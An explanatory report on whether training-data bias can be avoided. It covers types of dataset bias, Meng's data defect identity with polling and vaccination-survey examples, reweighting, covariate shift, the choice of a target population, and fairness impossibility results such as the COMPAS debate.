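# Whether training-data bias can be avoided, and how to audit a dataset for its intended use

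## What training-data bias is and what it means for a dataset to suit a use

Training-data bias is a systematic mismatch between the data an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from and the people or situations it is later used on. The term also covers data that match the world well but record something the developer does not want the model to repeat, such as past discrimination. Models of this kind reproduce these faults because they get their rules from examples rather than from a programmer. During training, the model makes a prediction about an example, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its next prediction slightly closer to the recorded answer. Over many repetitions, the model learns regularities in the examples, including ones nobody intended it to learn.

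The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, in stages. Developers first assemble a corpus, a large collection of text or images, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples from the corpus over weeks or months. In post-training, they shape how the model follows instructions and behaves by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

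Developers filter web pages before training on them, using automatic rules or classifiers (models that sort items into categories) to decide which documents stay in the corpus. Typical filters drop very short texts, pages with curly brackets (a sign of computer code) and near-duplicates, and some keep only what a classifier scores as high quality. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examined seven public corpora drawn from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Three of the corpora were filtered in very similar ways, yet a small language model trained to identify which of the three a passage came from was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. On an easier version with only two corpora, the model was right 88% of the time and two machine-learning researchers 63%. Modest differences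 in filtering therefore leave patterns in a corpus that a model can detect but a human reader will mostly miss. Mansour and Heckel first called these patterns "biases" but switched to "fingerprints" to avoid confusion with social prejudice.

### Different faults under one name

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, doubts that AI research has any unified definition of bias. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, consider "training data bias" too broad a phrase to be useful, because it covers faults that need different fixes. A hypothetical firm can help distinguish these faults. It has ten years of job applications on file, each with a manager's rating of the applicant, and plans to use them to train a model that will rank new applicants.

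The file includes only people who applied. If the firm advertised at four universities, graduates of those universities were more likely to be in the data, and the model may misjudge everyone else. This error is called selection bias, and it arises when some cases are more likely than others to enter the data. Suresh and Guttag point out that data from a smartphone app can have the same problem, because poorer and older people are less likely to own a smartphone.

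Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a chosen target share. If men sent 80% of the applications and the firm wants a dataset that is half men and half women, the gap is 30 percentage points. Selection bias often produces such a gap, but a gap can exist without it, since even a dataset of every application the firm received would be 80% male.

Association bias is a difference between groups in how often a label or trait occurs with them in a dataset. For example, managers might mark 6% of male applicants and 1% of female applicants as fit for senior posts. That gap might come from differences between the applicants or from the managers' judgment, and the data alone is not enough to tell which.

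If the ratings reflect the managers, the firm has label bias, which is error that arises because the recorded outcome is a poor or uneven measure of the thing of interest. Here, the firm wants to predict who will do the job well but has only records of who impressed a manager. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the problem with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more images of women. The other has a model that rarely predicts that women will make suitable employees. He adds many more female candidates to his data but sees no change, because the new records carry the same skewed ratings. Random errors in the ratings would have mattered less, since they tend to average out as the data grow. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan go further in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, arguing that more data makes a model better at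 capturing the flawed target.

Even if the ratings are accurate and nobody is missing, the men on file may have more management experience because earlier employers promoted men. A model that learns this true pattern will pass the old injustice on to new applicants. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias and note that it remains even with perfect sampling and measurement. Their example is image search. Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so a search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate, but Google chose to show a higher share of women. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan keep the word "biases" for incorrect associations and call the accurate ones "stereotypes". The distinction is useful, though few other writers follow it.

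Whether an accurate record counts as biased depends on how one thinks groups ought to compare. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, includes this judgment in its definition of historical bias, which exists when a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as sex or race, but in principle should not. The thesis also warns that different faults can look alike in the data. If the few women on file all came through one recruitment drive for junior posts, the data will link women with junior work, and the link will look the same as one left by historical discrimination.

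### Two measurements

The exact definitions of representation bias and association bias given here come from *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which uses them in experiments on models that match images with text.

For representation bias, choose a target share for each group, subtract the group's actual share of the data, ignore the sign, and take the largest result. With πₖ for the target share of group k and pₖ for its share of the data:

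representation bias = the largest value of |πₖ − pₖ| over all groups k

If men appear in 80% of images and the target is 50%, the result is |0.50 − 0.80| = 0.30.

For association bias, take a group and a label, and compare how often the label appears among members of the group and among everyone else. Repeat for every pair of group and label, and keep the largest difference:

association bias = the largest value of |P(label r, given group k) − P(label r, given not group k)| over all k and r

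A label on 6% of one group's images and 1% of the other's gives 0.05.

Representation bias and association bias can change independently. Suppose the firm has 1,000 applications, 800 from men and 200 from women, and managers marked 48 of the men (6%) and 2 of the women (1%) as fit for senior posts. Representation bias, measured against an equal split, is 0.30, and association bias is 0.05. If the firm discards 600 of the men's applications at random, 200 remain from each group and representation bias falls to zero. But about 12 of the remaining men (6%) are still marked as fit for senior posts, against 2 of the women (1%), so association bias stays at roughly 0.05.

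Association bias can mislead because it is a difference between rates, not a ratio. It is 0.05 for rates of 6% and 1% and also for rates of 50% and 45%, although the higher rate is six times the lower in the first case and only one-ninth greater in the second. Both measures also rely on the recorded labels being correct, so neither can show that a rating was unfair.

Both numbers depend on the chosen target as well as the data. If the firm expects 80% of future applicants to be men and wants its file to mirror them, the same 1,000 applications have a representation bias of zero. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave the target open because the right one varies with context. Even a perfect match with the population doesn't guarantee good results for everyone. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of an ideal sample, and Suresh and Guttag expect a model to be less reliable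 for that group because the training data includes so few of its members. A developer might then choose a target above 5%.

Association bias is also measured against an unstated target, equal rates across groups. Someone has to choose the groups and labels and decide that equality is the right comparison. It often is in hiring, but it may not be in medicine, where the meaning of a symptom can depend on the patient's sex. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not try to settle which attributes are relevant or which associations are acceptable, and they state that fairness cannot be reduced to statistical metrics.

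### Intended use and target population

A dataset can only be good or bad for a particular use, because the standard for judging it comes from outside the data. The intended use of a system is the stated task, users, affected people, setting and decisions for which a developer builds it. The target population is the people or cases the system will be used on. Fitness for use is how well a dataset supports one stated use, as opposed to its general quality. A change of place or date can be enough to make a dataset unsuitable. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data that represent Boston today but may not represent Indianapolis or the Boston of thirty years ago.

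Whether the firm's job applications are suitable data depends on the use. The skewed ratings make the file unsuitable for ranking new applicants, but an investigator who wants to know whether the managers favoured men needs those ratings as evidence, which "correcting" them would destroy.

A real dataset can also suit one use and not another. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss Adult, a set of nearly 50,000 records from the 1994 US census that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It is adequate for comparing two learning methods but gives poor evidence about how models treat different groups, because almost everyone recorded as Black or female falls below the income line. A standard model therefore classifies 91% of the Black records and nearly 93% of the female ones correctly, against 85% overall. Someone who took those figures at face value would conclude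 that such models favour disadvantaged groups, when they more often perform worse on those groups.

TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s, has 630 speakers, of whom 70% are men and 578 are white. Most were employees of the electronics company Texas Instruments. TIMIT gave speech recognition researchers a common benchmark when they badly needed one, but it would be a bad choice as the only training data for a voice assistant meant for the whole United States. ILSVRC, a widely used set of labelled photographs, sorts images into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. It helped image recognition research a great deal, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would not deploy a classifier trained on it without adapting it first. They would deploy one trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because digits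 look much the same wherever people write them.

Judging whether a dataset suits its use is harder for a pretraining corpus, which has no single intended use. People keep finding new tasks for such data, including some nobody had thought of when collection began, and a developer cannot anticipate every harm. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that corrections are much easier to design once the application and its cultural setting are fixed.

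### Three readings of "unavoidable"

People who call training-data bias unavoidable may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often gets used in support of another.

The broadest claim is that every finite dataset has some bias, because somebody had to decide whom to include, what to record and which categories to use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research on datasets, finds that even enormous collections keep the limitations that affect all datasets. Carefully repeating a procedure does not remove them. Researchers rebuilt part of ImageNet, the large image collection from which ILSVRC comes, by following its original method, and got data with different properties, largely because of small differences in how they combined the judgments of several annotators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise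 states that zero risk of bias is impossible. The claim is correct, but it applies equally to a dataset with a gap of 0.003 and one with a gap of 0.30, so it doesn't show how large the bias is.

Ferrara (2023) makes a narrower claim in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, that language models "inevitably absorb the biases" of internet text. Resnik gives an argument for why. Statistically, nurses in the United States are healthcare workers, are likely to wear blue at work, and are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the word's meaning, and the second is a harmless fact. The third is also a fact, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that the woman in the dress is likelier to be a nurse than the man in the suit. A model that learns only to predict text has no basis for telling these apart, since all three appear in its training text as patterns of words.

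Post-training adds human judgments about which outputs are acceptable. Resnik grants that this brings some progress but doubts that it can remove the bias completely, partly because the usual method also penalises the model for straying too far from its pretrained state, which contains both unwanted and useful patterns. He argues from the models' design in a position paper and does not measure how much bias remains. He also limits the argument's scope, saying that systems which learn from human language need not perpetuate its biases if their designers build them differently. His claim about the web does not apply to records that a hospital or an employer collects for itself.

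The last claim is that avoiding bias takes too much money, labour or data. Careful annotation was normal in earlier decades, but Paullada and colleagues describe how the field dropped it as "slow and expensive to acquire" when it turned to mass collection from the web. The collections are now so large that nobody can inspect them thoroughly. Correcting them can also mean losing data. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced their images and captions, they lost about 10% of the examples. Whether bias is unavoidable in this sense depends on how much a developer is willing to spend or give up, and a different developer, or a regulator, might set that limit elsewhere. TIMIT, for example, is 70% male, but its makers could have recruited more women even though any dataset is finite.

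Residual bias is the bias that remains after a developer's corrections, and a developer can respond to it in three ways. The first is to reduce it further, in the data or at a later stage. Google Translate, for instance, began to offer more than one translation when a Turkish pronoun leaves open whether a doctor is a man or a woman. The second is to disclose it, so that others can judge whether the dataset or the model suits their purpose. The third is to decline to build or deploy the system. Paullada and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing attempts to predict sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, where an audit found that the model had picked up on grooming and self-presentation. They quote other researchers' advice to ask "should it be solved?" of any such task before asking whether a machine can solve it.

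## Why a larger dataset does not cancel a skewed selection

A larger dataset reduces errors due to chance, but it does not correct selection bias. A random sample of 1,000 voters will usually contain slightly too many supporters of one candidate, and in a random sample of 100,000 the imbalance is typically ten times smaller. But if some people are less likely than others to enter a dataset, collecting more records in the same way leaves them underrepresented. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng compares random selection to stirring soup before tasting it. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size. Meng also derived a formula for the error when selection is not random.

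### The error of an average

A population has N people. Each person has a value G, which might be their income, or 1 if they plan to vote for a certain candidate and 0 if they don't. Each person also has a marker R, which is 1 if the dataset includes them and 0 if it doesn't. The dataset holds n people, a share f = n/N of the population. An analyst uses the average of G in the dataset to estimate the average of G in the population.

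To find the error, take averages over the whole population, including the people missing from the data. The average of R is f. The average of R × G is the sum of the recorded values divided by N, since everyone else contributes zero, and dividing that by f gives the sample average. So:

sample average − population average = average(R × G)/f − average(G)

= [average(R × G) − average(R) × average(G)]/f

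The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which is positive when people with high values are likelier to enter the data. A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f turns this into √((1 − f)/f). The result is Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the data defect correlation, the correlation across the population between a person's value and whether the dataset records that person. The middle term depends only on the share of the population recorded. It is about 10 when that share is 1%, 1 when the share is 50%, and 0 when the share is 100%. σ is the standard deviation of the values in the population. If everyone had the same value, σ would be zero and a single record would give the right answer.

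The identity is exact and holds for any dataset, random or not. It requires only that the recorded values are correct and that the people on record belong to the target population, as Meng (2022) points out in *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*.

Random selection keeps the error small by keeping ρ small. Chance alone produces a correlation of roughly 1/√N, which is less than 0.0001 for the 231 million people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016. When f is small, multiplying 1/√N by the middle term cancels N and leaves an error of about σ/√n, the textbook figure. This is why a pollster doesn't need a larger sample for a large country than for a small one. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. The error is ρ × √(N − 1) times the typical error of a random sample of the same size, so the same correlation multiplies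 the error by more in California than in Oklahoma, which has fewer people.

The effective sample size puts the damage in terms of data. It is the number of randomly chosen people whose average would typically be as far off. Setting σ/√(effective size) equal to the error in the identity gives, to a close approximation:

effective sample size = f/((1 − f) × ρ²)

The number of records affects accuracy only through f, the fraction of the population the dataset covers. Suppose a dataset covers half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people. If the correlation between being in the dataset and the value being measured is 0.05, which most researchers would call weak, the dataset's estimate is only as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

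### The 2016 US election

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that polls from the last weeks of the campaign together included answers from about 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. To estimate the correlation, he compared the choices stated by respondents to a large online survey, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with the actual result in each state. The correlations centred on zero for Clinton supporters and on about −0.005 for Trump supporters, which means that Trump supporters were slightly less likely to take part and state their choice.

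The standard deviation of a yes-or-no value is about 0.5 when the population splits nearly evenly, so:

error = −0.005 × √(0.99/0.01) × 0.5 ≈ −0.025

The combined polls would understate Trump's support by about 2.5 percentage points, the typical error of a random sample of 400. An analyst who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because a larger dataset makes analysts more confident in a biased estimate.

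A correlation of −0.005 looks negligible partly because readers judge it on a scale from −1 to 1. When a dataset records 1% of an evenly split population, the correlation can only range from about −0.1 to 0.1. Here, −0.005 means that 0.95% of Trump supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of other voters. If the pollsters doubled both rates, to 1.9% and 2.1%, they would have 4.6 million answers, but Trump supporters would still make up 47.5% of them instead of 50%.

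The example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what went wrong in 2016. The 1% is a rough guess, the correlation comes from one survey, and Meng deliberately left out the weighting that pollsters normally apply.

### Vaccination surveys

COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 provided a cleaner test, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting doses while several surveys asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. By May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with 75,000 responses a round, was 14 points too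 high. A poll by Axios and Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a round but was within about 4 points, and its margins of error contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine uptake was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have given. One reason was that the survey underrepresented people with at most a high-school education, who were less likely to have been vaccinated. They made up 21% of the weighted Facebook sample, compared with 39% of US adults. The CDC's count was imperfect, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming it was off by 5% or 10%, and the large surveys still did badly.

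Surveys in India and Germany had similar errors. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues found in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) that the Indian version of the Facebook survey, with 25,000 responses a week, had a median effective sample size of 2. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates among people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points.

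Small surveys can be biased too. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized US surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. An Indian telephone survey of 2,700 randomly chosen people was still 14 points too high on average, probably because those who answered differed from those who didn't. The Axios-Ipsos poll recruited its panel well, drawing it from postal addresses and giving tablets and internet access to people without internet access at home.

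### Data quality depends on the question

The identity gives a different ρ for every variable and every quantity an analyst might want to estimate. Meng therefore insists that data quality is always quality "for a particular study", and that it depends on the purpose, the method, and the records the analyst decides to use.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, accept in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to detect changes and compare places. A bias that stays the same from week to week disappears when one week's figure is subtracted from the next. They calculated that ranking the 50 states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on 27 March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

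Bradley and colleagues had objected that the bias affected trends too, since the survey also showed vaccination rising faster than it really did. Both sides are partly right, but the later analysis by Yang and colleagues mostly supports the designers. They put the survey's median effective sample size at 15 for estimating the level of US vaccination and 10,113 for estimating the change from one week to the next. The larger figure is only about 4% of the responses, but it is still a useful sample.

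Reinhart and Tibshirani also show that ρ is a poor general score for a dataset. It can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same, if vaccination becomes more common among the kind of people who answer surveys. It is also hard to interpret when the answers are false. In their example, an interviewer is so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have had the vaccine. Calculating ρ from the resulting error would suggest a large selection problem where there was none. Label bias in a training dataset would cause the same confusion.

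### Reweighting and its price

The usual fix is reweighting, or counting some records more than others so that group shares match a target. Each record's weight is the group's target share divided by the group's actual share. If a file has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, and the target is half each, group A's weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and group B's is 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each group then counts as 500 records.

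The price is precision, because half of the answer now rests on 100 people. Bradley and colleagues give the standard formula:

effective sample size = n/(1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the mean is 1 and CV² is about 1.78, so the effective size falls from 1,000 to 360. (This figure covers only the loss from unequal weights, not any bias that remains, and it assumes that values vary equally within the two groups.)

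Adding more records from an overrepresented group barely helps. Suppose a dataset has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, weighted so that the two groups count equally. Its effective size is 360. Increasing group A to 9,000 records raises the effective size only to 396, and no number of group A records can raise it above 400. Adding 100 group B records to the original dataset would raise it to about 655. Discarding group A records until the groups are equal would reduce it to 200.

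Reweighting helps when it lowers the data defect correlation enough to outweigh the lost precision. That depends on whether the people in the dataset resemble the missing people in their own group. The Household Pulse survey weighted its sample by age, sex, race and education and was still 14 points off. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence, which the survey did not weight by, contributed to the error. They also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll using only age and gender, to imitate the Facebook survey. The poll's error grew to 2 points, but the Facebook survey's error at the time was 11, so most of the difference came from who had taken part.

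Weighting can fail to correct the skew even in a variable that the weights include. Men are 52% of Indian adults but made up 84% of respondents to the Indian Facebook survey, and weighting reduced their share only to 66%. Yang and colleagues think this may be because Facebook based the weights on users' profiles, and people in India often share accounts or misreport their gender.

A group with no records cannot be reweighted, since its weight would be its target share divided by zero. The Household Pulse could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. Weighting their answers cannot show what the other households would have answered, unless one assumes that the two sets are alike. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) note in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that nobody can check such an assumption for people who never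 respond to surveys, because a survey cannot reach them. A web corpus has the same gap for people who never write online. A few records are much better than none. In one round of the Axios-Ipsos poll, leaving out the 21 people without their own internet access raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

### From averages to predictions

Meng's identity is about averages, and he left predictions about individuals to a later paper. But a model's accuracy is also an average, as Goldman and Tsotsos point out. It is the mean score over the target population when each image scores 1 if the model classifies it correctly and 0 if not. If easy images are more likely to end up in the test set, the measured accuracy will be too high, and a larger test set collected the same way will not correct it.

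A skewed selection can distort a dataset's average more than a model's individual predictions. Suppose that 20% of people in group A renew a subscription and 60% of people in group B do. A file with 900 records from A and 100 from B will show an overall renewal rate of 24%. If the firm's future customers are half A and half B, the true rate will be 40%, 16 points higher. But a model that takes the group as an input can learn each group's rate, and both predictions stay correct whatever the mix of customers.

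Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs differs between the training data and the target population but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short proof of why a model can cope with this shift. The true relation has the lowest expected error for any single input, so it also has the lowest expected error averaged over any mix of inputs, including the skewed mix in the training data.

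This works only if the model is "well specified", meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) began this line of research. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extended it by studying maximum likelihood, the ordinary method of choosing the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The paper proved that, for a large class of well-specified models and given enough data, no method beats maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even though maximum likelihood does not correct for the skew.

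The skew still increases the error. In the proof, the error grows with a quantity that compares how much information the training data contains about each parameter with how much each parameter matters in the target population. For the subscription model this quantity is 0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1, or about 5.6, and with balanced training data it would be 2. The skewed file of 1,000 records therefore gives about the same accuracy as 360 balanced records, the same figure as for reweighting. The 60% figure for group B is based on 100 people however the developer trains the model.

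For prediction, having enough records from every group matters more than matching each group's share of the population. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) notes that some researchers call data "representative" when it has enough examples to predict accurately for all relevant groups.

### When prediction fails too

Prediction goes wrong if the model is too simple. A model that can give only one number for everyone will learn 24%. Reweighting changes this to 40%, which is right on average but 20 points off for each group. Shimodaira showed that for a misspecified model with plenty of data, the best weight is an input's frequency in the target population divided by its frequency in the data. This weighting gives the best compromise the model can make, but it can't make a one-number model accurate for both groups.

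Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so flexible that they are approximately well specified. This is plausible, but flexibility doesn't help if the input omits information the model needs. If the firm's records do not show which group a customer belongs to, and nothing else in them indicates it, even the most flexible model will predict 24% for everyone. A translation system has the same problem with an ambiguous Turkish pronoun. If the rest of the sentence doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the system relies on the proportions in its training text, so skewed proportions matter a great deal.

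Missing coverage also harms prediction. If there are no records from group B, nothing in the data indicates 60%. A model can sometimes extrapolate. If the true relation between age and an outcome is a straight line, a model that has learned it from people aged 20 to 50 will also be right at 60, but data that stops at 50 cannot show that the line stays straight. Missing combinations of features also cause errors. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a classifier that recognises ships by the water around them. The water is a shortcut, an incidental feature that predicts the label in the data but not in use. If every ship in the training photographs is at sea, another million such photographs will not teach the model to recognise one in dry dock.

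Skewed selection is hardest to correct when it depends on the outcome itself. Suppose that in group B, people who renew are twice as likely to enter the file as people who don't. If the group's true renewal rate is 60%, the file will show 75%, and the model will learn that rate. Adding records collected in the same way or giving group B more weight won't help, because the relation between input and outcome is wrong in the data. The Household Pulse may have had this problem, since its error remained after weighting by the obvious characteristics, though false answers could also be responsible. Label bias has the same effect on a model.

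### Why the identity sets no minimum

Meng's identity breaks an error into terms but sets no lower limit on any of them, so it does not prove that bias is unavoidable. The error is zero if the data covers everyone or if the correlation ρ is zero, and random selection is designed to bring ρ close to zero. For the 2016 electorate, chance alone would produce a correlation about one-hundredth of the one Meng found for Trump supporters. A partial reduction in ρ also helps, since a 20% cut raises the effective sample size by more than half.

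A narrow intended use can make dataset bias solvable, so Goldman and Tsotsos claim more than the mathematics supports when they call it "an unsolvable problem". They argue that a dataset will differ greatly from a random sample however many factors its makers control. This is convincing for their target population, which is every photograph that a camera could take in a given domain. Even at modest resolution there are at least 10⁴⁰⁰ possible photographs, and nobody can list them and draw some at random. But they also discuss a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital, though not for others.

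A developer cannot calculate ρ from the dataset alone. Everyone in the data has R = 1, so the data contains no direct evidence of how those people differ from everyone else. Elections and vaccination campaigns are unusual because an outside count eventually provides the true figure. Where there is no such count, Meng suggests following up some of the people who did not respond, or borrowing a plausible value of ρ from a similar study.

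Even a rough estimate of the data defect correlation can be enough to choose between two datasets. Meng compares a random survey of 1% of a population, of whom 60% respond, with an administrative file that covers 80% of the population but was not designed as a sample. The file gives the more accurate average unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the file covers only half of the population, the threshold drops to about 13 times.

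## Whether there is a neutral target to correct a dataset towards

Meng's identity measures error against the average of a target population, so someone has to choose that population first. Some writers think bias is unavoidable because no such choice is neutral. *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that data collection "can never be objective" and that curating a training set is a political act, in which the curator picks a view of the world that the system then passes on.

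Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of engineers for training an image generator, and 50 of them show women. The photographs could match engineers as they are today, the people who will use the generator, or the engineers there would be if nobody had ever kept women out of the profession. Say that women are 15% of engineers and 50% of users, and would be 30% of engineers without past discrimination. The developer can count the first two groups, but the 30% is a guess about a world nobody can observe. The representation bias (the gap between the actual share and the target share) then depends on the target:

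| Women in the photographs | Target: engineers today (15%) | Target: no past discrimination (30%) | Target: users (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 15% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 |

Going from 15% to 50% women removes the bias by one measure and creates it by another. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) ran into this with generated pictures of computer programmers. If every style of clothing ought to be equally common, making the clothes more varied is an improvement. But when the researchers took 48 pictures from Google Images as the target, more variety made the score worse, because most of those programmers wore informal clothes. (Search results are a weak stand-in for real programmers, since Google adjusts some of them, as it did for "CEO".)

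The intended use can sometimes settle which target to choose. Google's Gemini once generated images of racially diverse Nazis. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a failure to separate prejudice from legitimate differences between groups. The paper distinguishes descriptive tests, which are based on the world as it is, from normative tests, which are based on how it should be. A history lesson needs the descriptive standard, while a picture of "an engineer" for a careers leaflet might reasonably follow the normative one.

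Researchers often don't state the target. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that more than half never specified whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) found that 155 of 189 papers on AI bias did not explicitly define "bias". "Representative" can be just as vague. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* notes that researchers sometimes use it for a subset that resembles the original dataset, which doesn't show that the subset resembles anyone outside that dataset.

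### Assumptions the data cannot check

Even a developer who wants a dataset to match the world as it is may not know what the world is like, because the records may be inaccurate. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) distinguishes the quality a decision-maker cares about from the recorded version of it. Under the worldview "what you see is what you get", the two are essentially the same. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) compares this worldview with "we're all equal", the assumption that groups do not differ in the quality itself.

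Courts, for example, want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show who was arrested again. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the records will exaggerate that group's reoffending. Under the first worldview, a gap in arrests is information the model should use, while under the second it is label bias the developer should remove. Actual reoffending is usually impossible to measure, so the arrest data can't show which worldview is right.

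### When fair predictions conflict

People who agree on the target population and trust the records can still disagree about which of a model's results should be equal across groups. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups.

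Both were right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labelled low risk.
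- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool labelled high risk.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool correctly labels p(1 − FNR)N of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

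If a tool for predicting reoffending has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rate must also differ, unless it never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the base rates are 50% and 20%, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In the first group, it correctly labels 400 of the 500 reoffenders high risk and wrongly labels 100 of the other 500, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it correctly labels 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly labels 40 of the other 800, a rate of 5%.

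Equalising the false positive rates would make high-risk labels more reliable for one group than for the other. If the tool wrongly labelled only 5% of non-reoffenders in the first group and still missed 20% of reoffenders, 94% of its high-risk labels there would be correct, compared with 80% in the second group. A judge would then have reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's group. In the Florida data on 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

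Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability. They set three conditions. Calibration within groups requires that, for example, 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 30% turn out to be positive cases (here, reoffenders). Balance for the positive class requires that positive cases receive the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for negative cases. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, meaning that the recorded features determine each person's outcome with certainty.

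Better data does not remove this conflict unless it makes prediction nearly perfect. The proof already assumes that whoever assigns the scores, whether a person or an algorithm, knows the true share of positive cases for every combination of recorded features, which no finite dataset can provide. The theorem is about predictions and does not show that any dataset is flawed or beyond correction. It also takes the base rates as given. Someone who thinks "we're all equal" would reply that Florida's 51% and 39% measure arrests, and that the true rates might be equal.

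Equal selection rates are another possible target, but they force errors when the groups' base rates differ. If a tool labels 35% of both groups high risk when the base rates are 50% and 20%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of each group. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites the general result that, under equal selection rates, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 30 percentage points here.

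How much each inequality matters depends on what happens to the people labelled high risk. If the label adds two years to a sentence, false positive rates of 20% and 5% mean that people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve an average of 0.3 years longer than such people in the second. If the label brings extra support, those in the first group are more likely to receive help they did not need. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

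### Allowing small differences

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few developers need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a grid of whole percentages to count the mathematically possible combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV. They found 3,640 when the rates had to match exactly between groups and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

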